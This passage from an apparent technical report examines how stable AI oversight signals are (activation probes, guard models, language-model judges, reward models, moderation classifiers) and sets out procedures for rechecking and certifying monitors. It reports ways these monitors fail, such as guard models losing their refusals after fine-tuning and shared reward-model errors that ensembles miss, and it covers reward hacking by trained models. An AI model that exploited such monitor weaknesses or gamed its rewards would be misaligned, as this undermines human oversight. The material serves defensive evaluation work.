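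The real updates in the other studies did not cause a general collapse, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that 1° of drift destroys a safety classifier. When accuracy fell to 52% in the experiment, though, the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team watching confidence alone might have missed the failure.

### Guard models that fine-tuning has damaged

Some monitors are language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. A team may fine-tune such a guard model for its own field, which changes the monitor but not the model it watches. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (May 2026) that guard models can lose their protective function this way even if the new training data is harmless.

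In the worst of three cases, a guard model that had refused 85% of harmful test prompts refused none after fine-tuning. The measurement is weak because it used only 20 prompts and counted refusals by searching each model's outputs for refusal phrases. Another guard model scored 5% before fine-tuning and 15% after, which suggests the test did not capture how that model normally reports harm. The result is still a good reason to recheck a guard model after any fine-tuning, though it can't reliably show how often the damage occurs.

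### A recheck procedure

The team should recheck the monitor before the new model goes into use. Any change to the watched model's weights, including a small adapter, should trigger a recheck. So should a change to the system prompt or chat format, because the activations then come from different input. Quantization and changes to the serving hardware justify at least a spot check. Bakker and Louizos found an average loss of 3.6 points after 4-bit quantization of Qwen2.5-3B. If an outside provider can update the model without notice, the team should run the check on a schedule.

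A team with many monitors can recheck the most vulnerable first. Duan used information available before the update to predict the damage, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC. They are accurate enough to set the order of checks, but not to justify skipping any.

When it first deploys the monitor, the team should store the following, none of it used to train the probe:

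- Several thousand harmless texts from normal traffic, with their activations and scores. As shown earlier, 1,000 are too few to set a 1% threshold precisely.
- A few hundred labeled harmful texts covering every category of misuse. With 200 texts, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 3 points.
- Separate unlabeled texts with their activations, for realignment.
- The model's answers, if the monitor classifies answers.

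The team should also keep the labeled training set. After the update, the team scores the stored texts with the frozen probe and threshold, then compares the false-positive rate, the detection rate in each category and the verdict on each text with those from before the update. It should keep half of the harmless and harmful texts out of any repair and use them to test the repair.

| Result on the stored texts | Action |
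|---|---|
| Both rates remain within the agreed limits | Keep the monitor and threshold |
| The false-positive rate has moved, and detection is adequate with a new threshold | Reset the threshold |
| Detection is too low at any acceptable threshold, and realignment restores it | Realign, then reset the threshold |
| Realignment does not restore detection | Retrain on the new activations, then set a new threshold |
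| The retrained probe also fails | Try other layers or another kind of monitor |

Retraining often takes less work than its place in this order suggests. The labels apply to the texts, so a team that kept its training set can run it through the new model and train a new probe without relabeling anything. Realignment is more useful if the labeled data are lost or confidential. It may also change fewer verdicts than retraining, because it approximates the old scores.

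For a guard model, the team can score the same stored texts before and after fine-tuning. Guard models have no direct equivalent of realigning a probe's input, but the team can keep using the previous version until a new one passes.

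## Testing language-model judges, reward models and moderation classifiers

A language-model judge usually samples its verdicts at random, so testing its stability requires running it several times on the same input. Reward models and most moderation classifiers compute a score directly, and apart from rounding differences, that score stays the same until someone retrains the model. Their stability tests therefore need several training runs.

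### What to vary when testing a judge

| What changes | What stays the same | What a changed verdict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random sampling | Judge, prompt, answers and their order | Noise in a single run |
| The wording of the prompt | Judge, answers and their order | Sensitivity to the wording |
| The order of the answers | Judge, prompt and answers | A preference for a position |
| The judge model | Prompt, answers and their order | Dependence on the choice of judge |

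When testing the prompt, the order or the judge model, the team should run each version several times. With one run per version, it can't distinguish the effect of a new prompt from sampling noise.

### Repeated runs of the same judge

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On the SummaC benchmark, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, it reads two chatbots' replies in a two-turn conversation and picks the better one or declares a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

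| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most repeatable of the three models, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two runs of Qwen3 disagreed on average on between 26% and 39% of the conversations.

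Some of this reflects the difficulty of the task. Different people's verdicts on MT-Bench had an alpha of 0.48, so Qwen3's repeated verdicts agreed only a little better than those of different people. The fairer comparison would be with how well a person agrees with their own earlier verdicts, but nobody measured that. Repeatability also depended on the criterion. When the judges graded summaries from 1 to 5, all three were much less repeatable on fluency than the two better ones were on coherence.

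*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer tasks and many more runs. For each of 29 tasks, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two answers 50 times. The paper reports 86% agreement within a judge and 76% between judges, but the two figures measure different things.

The 86% is the average share of runs that gave the majority verdict, and two single runs agree less often than that. The share of runs that departed from the majority averaged 3% on the 14 most stable tasks and 24% on the other 15. Ignoring ties, the self-consistency formula then puts agreement between two runs between 79% and 86%.

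The tasks were designed to be a hard test: both answers to each question were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge's decisions would probably be more repeatable when one answer is clearly worse.

### Changing the judge, the prompt or the order

The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Each majority was taken over 50 runs, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, and most of it must come from differences between the judges. With only 29 tasks, however, a 95% interval for the agreement runs from about 58% to 88%. In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1-mini returned a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

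Yagubyan also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The majority verdict from 20 runs matched the one from 50 runs about 97% of the time, so sampling noise alone might account for one of the five changes.

The evidence on answer order is harder to interpret because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have favoured its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. It preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards whichever answer comes first. But the experiment randomized the order between runs, and the paper also uses "A" for the answers that GPT-4o-mini had written.

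Randomizing the order of the answers can also make a judge look noisier than it is. If a judge always picks the first answer, its verdict never changes when the order is fixed, but two runs with random orders will disagree half of the time. To separate the order effect from random variation, a team can run each order several times and record which answer wins. Suppose answer A wins 90% of runs when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The order effect is then 60 percentage points, and A wins 60% of the time averaged over both orders. Two runs agree 82% of the time with A first and 58% with A second, but only 52% of the time if each run uses a random order.

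### What temperature zero and majority voting fix

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always outputs the most probable token. In Yagubyan's experiment, setting the temperature to zero reduced the average share of dissenting runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to rounding and batching on the provider's hardware. Answer order may also have contributed. One task still had an even split at temperature zero, as would happen if a fully deterministic judge always chose the first answer and the order was random. The improvement is also slightly overstated, because the tests at temperature zero used only ten runs. A judge equally likely to choose either answer shows an average dissent of 38% in ten runs and 44% in fifty.

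Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge repeatable, just as fixing the seed makes training repeatable. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the single most likely text can lead to a verdict that most sampled texts would not reach. The team will then see the same verdict on every run, even though a small change to the prompt may produce a different one.

Majority voting, by contrast, uses the variation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested both methods against human labels on SummaC. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

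| Judge | One sampled run (± standard deviation) | No sampling | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The paper concludes that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the losses are between 0.2 and 0.7 points and none exceeds the standard deviation between runs, so the harm may not be real. The gains from voting are more convincing, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen3, where the majority vote did better than the best of the three runs.

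Voting requires many runs on close cases, as it does for ensembles. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. For the 15 less stable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs did not reach 95%.

Majority voting over repeated runs of a judge can't correct a bias that all the runs share. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 80% of the time, a majority of 11 runs in a fixed order will pick it 99% of the time. Running half of the votes in each order cancels this effect. To offset a bias from the prompt or the judge model, the vote has to include several prompts and several judges.

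Yagubyan describes runs that disagree with the majority verdict as "incorrect outcomes" and expects about 14 of them on a 100-question leaderboard. However, the majority verdict may be wrong, and disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel when wins are totalled. With the same mix of tasks and no ties, the number of wins would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about three.

### A repeatable judge that disagrees with people

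In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models and nine people score 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) |
| Average distance from people's scores | 27.7 (25.7 to 29.9) | 18.6 (17.0 to 20.5) |
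| Average excess over people's scores | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more repeatable judge's scores agreed less with human scores. The evidence for this is strong when agreement is measured by the distance between scores, because the 95% intervals in brackets are far apart, but weak when it is measured by correlation, because the intervals overlap. Much of the extra distance comes from Llama's higher scores, which a team could correct by subtracting a constant.

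Two judges are too few to show that more repeatable judges are generally less accurate. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and the results could differ for answers from better models. The experiment does show that a judge could pass a repeatability test and still give poor scores. For mathematics questions, Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's.

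All of these experiments used judges that are well behind the best models of 2026. Newer judges may be more repeatable, so a team should measure how repeatable its own judge is instead of relying on these rates.

### When the tested model changes its answer

In a safety test, the tested model also samples its answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each answer was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

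Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. A single differing answer among the 20 puts a request in this group, so the share would grow with more samples. Between 7% and 12% of requests were unstable by a stricter measure, which required that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. At temperature zero, 9.5% of requests still received different labels across five seeds, compared with 19.6% at temperature 1.

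A single answer's label matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.4% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 95% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per request. Three samples are reasonable for estimating how a model usually behaves, but a majority label can hide rare harmful answers. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 20 attempts on average, the majority label will usually be "refusal", yet a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For harmful requests, the team should estimate how often the model complies.

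### Rescoring stored answers

When a verdict changes between two safety tests, either the model gave a different answer or the judge scored a similar answer differently. A team can separate these causes by storing the answers:

1. Generate several answers to each request and save them.
2. Run the judge several times on each saved answer.
3. Calculate how often two verdicts on the same saved answer differ.
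4. Calculate how often two verdicts differ when they concern separate answers to the same request.
5. Score the same saved answers with another judge.

Let $v$ be the probability that the judge flags a particular answer. Averaging over answers to the same request gives

$$C_{\text{same answer}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)], \qquad C_{\text{new answer}} - C_{\text{same answer}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(v).$$

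Suppose a judge's verdicts differ 4% of the time when it grades the same answer twice and 12% of the time when it grades two separate answers from the tested model. The judge's noise then accounts for 4 of the 12 percentage points, and variation between answers accounts for the other 8. If the judge decided every verdict by coin toss, both rates would be 50%, and the tested model would contribute nothing to the instability.

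Rescoring with the same judge can't reveal errors that the judge repeats, so the procedure includes another judge. A judge at temperature zero may give an answer the same label nearly every time and still separate refusal from compliance at an odd point. Small differences between answers then look like changes in the tested model's behaviour.

Larsen scored Llama 3.1 8B's stored answers with two judges. The figures in the middle column appear to come from the study's original judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

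| Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with more than one label | 32% | 27.3% |
| Requests with fewer than 16 of 20 labels alike | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Answers labeled as refusals | 83.1% | 79.3% |

Both columns use the same answers, so the differences between the columns come entirely from the judges. Most of the instability remained whichever judge was used, which suggests that much of it comes from the answers.

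The Llama and Claude judges agreed on 89% of about 35,000 answers from two models, according to the paper's detailed results (its summary gives 91.7%). They agreed much less on which answers fully complied, and these are the answers that matter most. Llama labeled 1,955 answers as full compliance and Claude labeled 2,915, but only 1,417 answers received that label from both, a positive agreement of 0.58. Claude found full compliance in 940 answers that Llama had labeled as refusals. Switching the judge from Llama to Claude would raise the number of answers counted as fully compliant by about half, without any change in the tested models.

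### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. If the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, the standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

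A score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Two replicates can therefore give an answer very different scores and still rank all the answers the same way. Before comparing replicates, a team should subtract each prompt's average score, or compare which answer each replicate ranks highest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead added a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

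### Reward models with different seeds

The same paper is still useful evidence on how seeds affect reward models, although its T5 models are old and have at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, producing 25 reward models per size and task. Their accuracy on new preference pairs was almost the same, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

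Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers. The next table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same summary of a Reddit post.

| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

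The results were similar for smaller models and for replies by a chat assistant. Models with different pretraining seeds chose the same answer out of 16 only 39 to 45% of the time. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Two reward models can select different answers with little harm if both answers are good. To measure how much the difference mattered, Eisenstein and colleagues took the summary that each reward model scored highest out of 64 and scored it with the other models. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The selected summary scored 2.88 on the model that selected it, 2.63 on models with the same pretraining seed and 2.35 on models with a different one. About three quarters of the apparent improvement over a random summary therefore remained when the pretraining seed changed,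 and the rest was specific to the model that made the selection.

### Reward hacking and shared errors

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model because it trains a language model to produce whatever scores highly. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the scores, which is called reward hacking. As this training went on, reward models trained with different seeds agreed less and less about the language model's answers.

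Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with single models. When a single large reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% for those whose members had different pretraining seeds. These comparisons were scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have shared some of the ensembles' errors, but ensembles also did better than single models when an independent language model was the judge.

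The reward-model ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's replies were lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries became twice as long. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

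### What ten heads on one base cannot reveal

Pretraining several reward models takes a lot of compute, so some teams build an ensemble from a single model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model based on Gemma 2B. They then added nine more "heads", each a list of weights that turns the model's final activations into a score. They froze the base and trained all ten heads for half a pass through the preference data.

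The ten heads disagreed considerably. Their scores for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2, and the difference between their scores for the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially. The paper attributes this disagreement to limited data and randomness in training. It describes the heads as independently trained reward models, although all ten shared a base model and a dataset.

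The mathematics of the heads suggests a narrower explanation. Head $i$ scores an answer as $w_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations from the frozen base. Its loss on a preference pair is

$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-w_i\cdot(h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}})}\right),$$

which is logistic regression on the difference between two lists of activations. As with a logistic probe, this loss is convex. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, two heads that train on the same batches can move closer together but never further apart. The disagreement is therefore probably left over from the heads' random starting weights, and longer training might have removed much of it. The researchers used a more complex optimizer, so this isn't certain.

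Such an ensemble can't show how scores would change with another pretraining seed, another fine-tuning run of the base or another sample of preferences. It also can't detect differences that the base doesn't represent. If the base's activations for a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one are nearly the same, every head gives the two answers nearly the same score.

Banerjee and colleagues make reinforcement learning more cautious by penalizing a language model more strongly for moving away from its original behaviour when the ten heads disagree about an answer. This offers little protection against errors that all ten heads share, since low disagreement weakens the penalty. A team that wants to test a reward model's stability should retrain at least the whole fine-tuning stage on new samples of preferences and, if possible, compare reward models built on different base models.

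### Moderation classifiers that disagree about posts

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) looked for predictive multiplicity in classifiers that detect toxic posts. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, with different seeds. The resulting classifiers had similar average accuracy, but for about 30% of posts, the decision to remove them could change with the seed.

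That figure is higher than churn, as are other counts of disputed items. Two of the classifiers would disagree on 15% of all posts if the classifiers split evenly on each disputed post, and on about 5% if only one in ten differed from the rest on each.

Gomez and colleagues found that classifiers often disagreed even about posts on which all the human annotators agreed. Ambiguous text is a poor explanation for those disagreements, though some disagreement is understandable because people also argue about what counts as toxic. Arbitrary decisions were also more common for posts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for posts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist, so these decisions may harm some groups more than others.

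They compare such a decision to a judge deciding a case by coin flip, and argue that it conflicts with freedom of expression, non-discrimination and fair procedure. A restriction on speech should have a justification, and the choice of random seed doesn't provide one. The affected user can't discover the problem by testing the deployed classifier, because it may give the same answer every time. Only the platform can retrain the classifier to see whether the decision changes.

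Human moderators are also inconsistent, so replacing classifiers with people wouldn't necessarily make decisions less arbitrary. A platform could instead keep the classifier and send content for review when replicates of the classifier disagree about it.

### Commercial services that change without notice

A team that buys moderation scores usually can't retrain the classifier, but the provider can. For example, the developers of Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, retrain it from time to time. Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues showed in 2023 that rescoring the outputs of the language models in HELM, a public benchmark, with a newer version of the service changed the models' toxicity ranking. Researchers who compare a new model's scores with old published ones can therefore mistake a change in the service for a difference between models.

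Staying on a fixed version, if the provider allows it, avoids most of the problem. Otherwise, the team can keep a set of texts and send them to the service on a schedule. Sending them twice on the first day measures ordinary noise. If 4 of 2,000 verdicts differ between those two runs, and 30 differ from the original verdicts a month later, the provider has very probably changed something. Texts with scores near the threshold reveal small changes sooner, but only a random sample of traffic shows how many ordinary verdicts have changed.

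The stored texts also help show whether a trend comes from the posts or from the service. Suppose a service flagged 2.0% of posts as toxic in January and 3.0% in June. If the June version flags 2.8% of the stored January posts, most of the apparent increase came from changes in the service, because the rate under the June version rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%.

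## Deciding whether an oversight signal is stable enough

The harm from instability depends on how a team uses the signal, so each use needs its own statistic and limit.

| Use | Main statistic | Instability that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on one flag | Share of replicates that also flag the item, and how often such flags are right | Flags that few replicates repeat are right too rarely to justify the action |
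| Tracking an alarm rate | Each monitor's flag rate on the same traffic | The gap between monitors is as large as the trend |
| Comparing two AI systems | Difference between the systems' rates, across replicates | A noticeable share of replicates reverse the order |
| Certifying a monitor | Share of replicates that meet the standard | Fewer replicates pass than the certificate implies |

### Acting on one flag

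Suppose a team considers suspending an innocent user four times as bad as leaving a harmful account active. If $q$ is the probability that a flagged account is harmful, suspending it has an expected loss of $4(1-q)$ and leaving it active has an expected loss of $q$. The team should suspend the account only if $q$ is above 80%.

Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 accounts and reviewers find that 84% of the flags are right, a rate that seems high enough to justify suspending every account. Most replicates flag only the same 800 of those accounts. If 95% of the flags on those 800 are right and only 40% on the other 200 are, the team should suspend the 800 and send the 200 to a reviewer. If 85% of the flags on the 200 were right, the error rate would give the team no reason to treat them differently, but those users could still object that the monitor would not have flagged them with another seed.

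The team can make this distinction by running replicates only on flagged transcripts. If the monitor flags 1% of transcripts, running ten replicates on those adds 10% to the compute used for monitoring. But this won't uncover harmful transcripts that the deployed monitor missed.

Precision is hard to achieve when harm is rare. In a footnote, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting mental health emergencies to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that rate, a million messages would include 100 that indicate an emergency. A monitor with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would find 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A team using such a monitor needs human review even if every replicate raises the same flags.

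### Tracking an alarm rate

Suppose a team replaces its monitor between two periods. Its dashboard shows that 1.00% of transcripts raised a flag in the old period and 1.40% in the new one, an increase of 40%. The team then runs both monitors on the stored transcripts from both periods:

| | Old traffic | New traffic | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 1.00% | 1.08% | 0.08 points |
| New monitor | 1.30% | 1.40% | 0.10 points |
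| Gap between monitors | 0.30 points | 0.32 points | |

There are two ways to split the apparent rise of 0.40 points:

$$0.40 = \underbrace{(1.30-1.00)}_{\text{monitor}} + \underbrace{(1.40-1.30)}_{\text{traffic}} = \underbrace{(1.08-1.00)}_{\text{traffic}} + \underbrace{(1.40-1.08)}_{\text{monitor}}.$$

The change of monitor accounts for 0.30 to 0.32 points of the rise, or 75 to 80% of it. By either monitor's count, flags became about 8% more common, not 40%.

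Running only the old monitor on the new traffic would have shown most of this, but not whether the two monitors agree about the trend. If the new monitor had flagged 1.45% of the old traffic, with the other three figures unchanged, the old monitor would show a rise from 1.00% to 1.08% and the new one a fall from 1.45% to 1.40%. In that case, the team should read a sample of the transcripts on which the monitors disagree before reporting any trend.

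The remaining rise may also be too small to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 independent transcripts per period, the old monitor's rise of 0.08 points has a standard error of 0.045 points. A million transcripts per period would reduce the standard error to 0.014 points. The gap between monitors is easier to measure because both score the same transcripts. If they disagree on 0.5% of 100,000 transcripts, the gap of 0.30 points has a standard error of about 0.02 points.

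If the old monitor is no longer available, replicates of the new one provide a rough estimate of how much the two monitors' flag rates would differ from retraining alone. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the replicates' flag rates on the same traffic. Two monitors from the same learning process will differ by up to about $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.8s$ in 95% of cases. If $s$ is 0.15 points, the limit is 0.42 points, and retraining alone could explain the whole apparent rise.

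Such gaps matter more when the event is rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so false alarms on another 0.01% of messages would double the reported rate. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably and that later figures might not be comparable.

The same design works for judges. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a language model with search tools judged whether citations were real. To check whether the judge had changed between periods, the researchers had it judge 500 old citations again with identical prompts and kept both verdicts. Of the citations it had originally judged real, it judged 117 of 121 from one period and 102 of 105 from another real again. Most of the changes involved citations that it could not verify in one of the two runs. A team testing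 any judge should run each version several times.

If the monitored system changed between the periods too, the team should first recheck any frozen probe for staleness.

### Comparing two AI systems

Suppose a monitor flags 2.0% of system A's answers and 1.6% of system B's, and that each rate varies between replicates with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rates, the difference has a standard deviation of

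$$0.2\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

When the same replicate scores both A and B, a stricter replicate will usually flag more answers from each, so their flag rates are correlated. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the difference between the two rates is 0.09 points, and almost no replicate reverses their order. If different monitors scored A and B, $\rho$ would be 0, the standard deviation would be 0.28 points, and the order would reverse about 8% of the time.

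Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found reversals of this kind after changes to grading code. The developers of a benchmark that tests AI agents on airline customer service revised the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 tasks. When Liu regraded 800 stored conversations with the new criteria, 77 results changed, some in each direction. The models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places even though the conversations were the same.

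Even when two systems are scored by the same grader, it may make different errors on each. On another leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the benchmark by 13 points across nine models. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and all others counted as failures. It had graded 98% of the specialized agent's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own rule, the gap disappeared. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore report the share of each system's outputs that the monitor scored, and read a sample of its errors on each.

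Replacing a language-model judge can also change which items rank highest. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Between versions, the set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. These changes were 12, 35 and 14 percentage points larger, respectively, than those between repeated runs of one version, so about two thirds of Qwen's turnover would probably have occurred without a new version.

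Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before switching to it. The test uses a small set of items from the judge's own field, including some with known flaws:

1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, the team should not use it.
2. If the old and new versions rank the items less consistently than each version does when repeated, the team should rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
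3. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of items cross the cut-off, the team should recalibrate the scores.

They set these limits after seeing much of their data, so the limits need testing elsewhere. When they applied the test to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the test items crossed the cut-off, and the recommended response under the rule was to recalibrate. This small test identified the right kind of problem but understated its size. On a larger set of proposals, 33% crossed the cut-off, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

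Training noise in the monitored systems can matter as much as noise in the monitor. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every tested model more harmful, so that conclusion didn't depend on the seed. But if two fine-tuning methods were each run only once, a difference of 0.05 between their scores would mean little.

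### Certifying a monitor before use

A team certifies a monitor by checking it against a fixed standard, and small differences near the limit can decide the outcome. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (August 2026) simulated a rise in disinformation in the traffic checked by Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier. They then fine-tuned the classifier five times on the same 480 labeled examples, with a different seed each time. To pass, a model had to detect at least 76.05% of unsafe items and block no more than 6.92% of safe ones.

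| Test set | Unsafe items detected | Safe items blocked | Seeds that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,820 items, 573 of them unsafe | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | 1 of 5 |
| 300 items, 47 of them unsafe | 74.5–80.9% | 4.7–5.5% | 4 of 5 |

On both test sets, the outcome depended on the seed, and at least three models passed the small test but failed the large one. The large test is more reliable. The small test has only 47 unsafe items, so one item changes the detection rate by 2.1 points, and with its 253 safe items, a blocking rate near 7% has a standard error of 1.6 points. The original classifier failed the small test but passed the large one, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary in this case.

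Sandoval and Topcu also tested the fine-tuned classifiers with a probe that reads their activations and reverses verdicts it estimates to be wrong. They refitted the probe after each fine-tuning run. With the probe, all five seeds passed the large test and four passed the small one. The fifth missed passing the small test by one unsafe item. On the large test, the standard deviation of the detection rate across seeds fell from 1.9 to 0.4 points.

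These results are a reason to certify the learning process as well as the deployed model. A team that happened to train the one passing classifier could have certified it correctly, but the next fine-tuning run might well have failed. Testing several runs would have revealed this and shown that adding the probe fixed it. Without that test, a team might also keep trying seeds until one passed, and so overestimate how good that model was.

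Failures of models that nobody deployed don't harm users. This is a good reason not to reject a model that meets the standard on a large independent test set merely because other replicates fail. For the same reason, a certificate for the training process can't replace a test of the deployed model.

However, the objection applies only while the model stays frozen and the traffic resembles the test set. After the next retraining, a different model from the same process will be in use. If replicates behave differently on new material, that also shows the original test left an important part of their behavior unchecked. The sensible compromise is to certify each deployed model individually and use the results for the process to decide how much testing a retrained model needs.

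Similarly, the machine learning development cycle that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, worked out with the company Daedalean has separate steps for verifying the learning process and the finished model. A later project covers the robustness and stability of both the algorithm and the model, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*.

Five seeds are too few to certify a process. One pass in five is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. If all five pass, the true rate could easily be 80%, since a process with that rate would pass five times in a row about a third of the time. A team needs 29 passes out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of retrainings would pass.

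Some monitors are less sensitive to their seed. For the guard models in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on unsafe prompts had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.1 points across three seeds. By contrast, three seeds of a small Turkish language model in *ufakzeka-1* (2026) had 30, 46 and 59 failures on one of its developers' acceptance tests. Whether the spread matters for certification depends on the margin by which the average model clears the limit. A standard deviation of one point is harmless when that margin is five points, but not when it is half a point.

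### Three reasons to worry less

When a team looks only at totals, individual errors average out if flips in the two directions are about equally common and largely independent. Khatri's probes come close to this balance when they read the twentieth generated token. Between pairs of runs, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, a net change of only 142 out of 488,070.

Retraining can instead shift many items in the same direction. Sandoval and Topcu's five fine-tuned classifiers blocked between about 147 and 190 of the same 2,247 safe items. In the trend example, the new monitor likewise flagged 30% more of the old traffic. Before relying on averages, a team should measure how much the flag rate varies across replicates, overall and for any group whose rate it will report.

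Flips near the threshold are close calls, and so mostly harmless, if the scores are calibrated and the team has set the threshold where acting and not acting have equal expected losses. In the suspension example, an account with a 79% probability of being harmful has an expected loss of 0.84 if the team suspends it and 0.79 if it doesn't, so a flip makes little difference. For an account with a probability of 40%, the expected losses are 2.4 and 0.4, so a flip matters much more.

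But an item that scores near the threshold in one replicate may score far from it in another. Many teams also set their thresholds to produce a fixed false-positive rate or to match the number of reviewers, so a score at the threshold may represent a probability well above or below the break-even point. Even when an item is a close call for every model, the decision matters to the person whose account the team suspends.

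The third argument is that a deployed model is fixed, so its verdicts never flip. This can be true, as it was for Khatri's probes under high-precision arithmetic when only the batch size changed. But verdicts can flip if the arithmetic is less precise, the judge samples its verdicts, or the monitored model writes different text.

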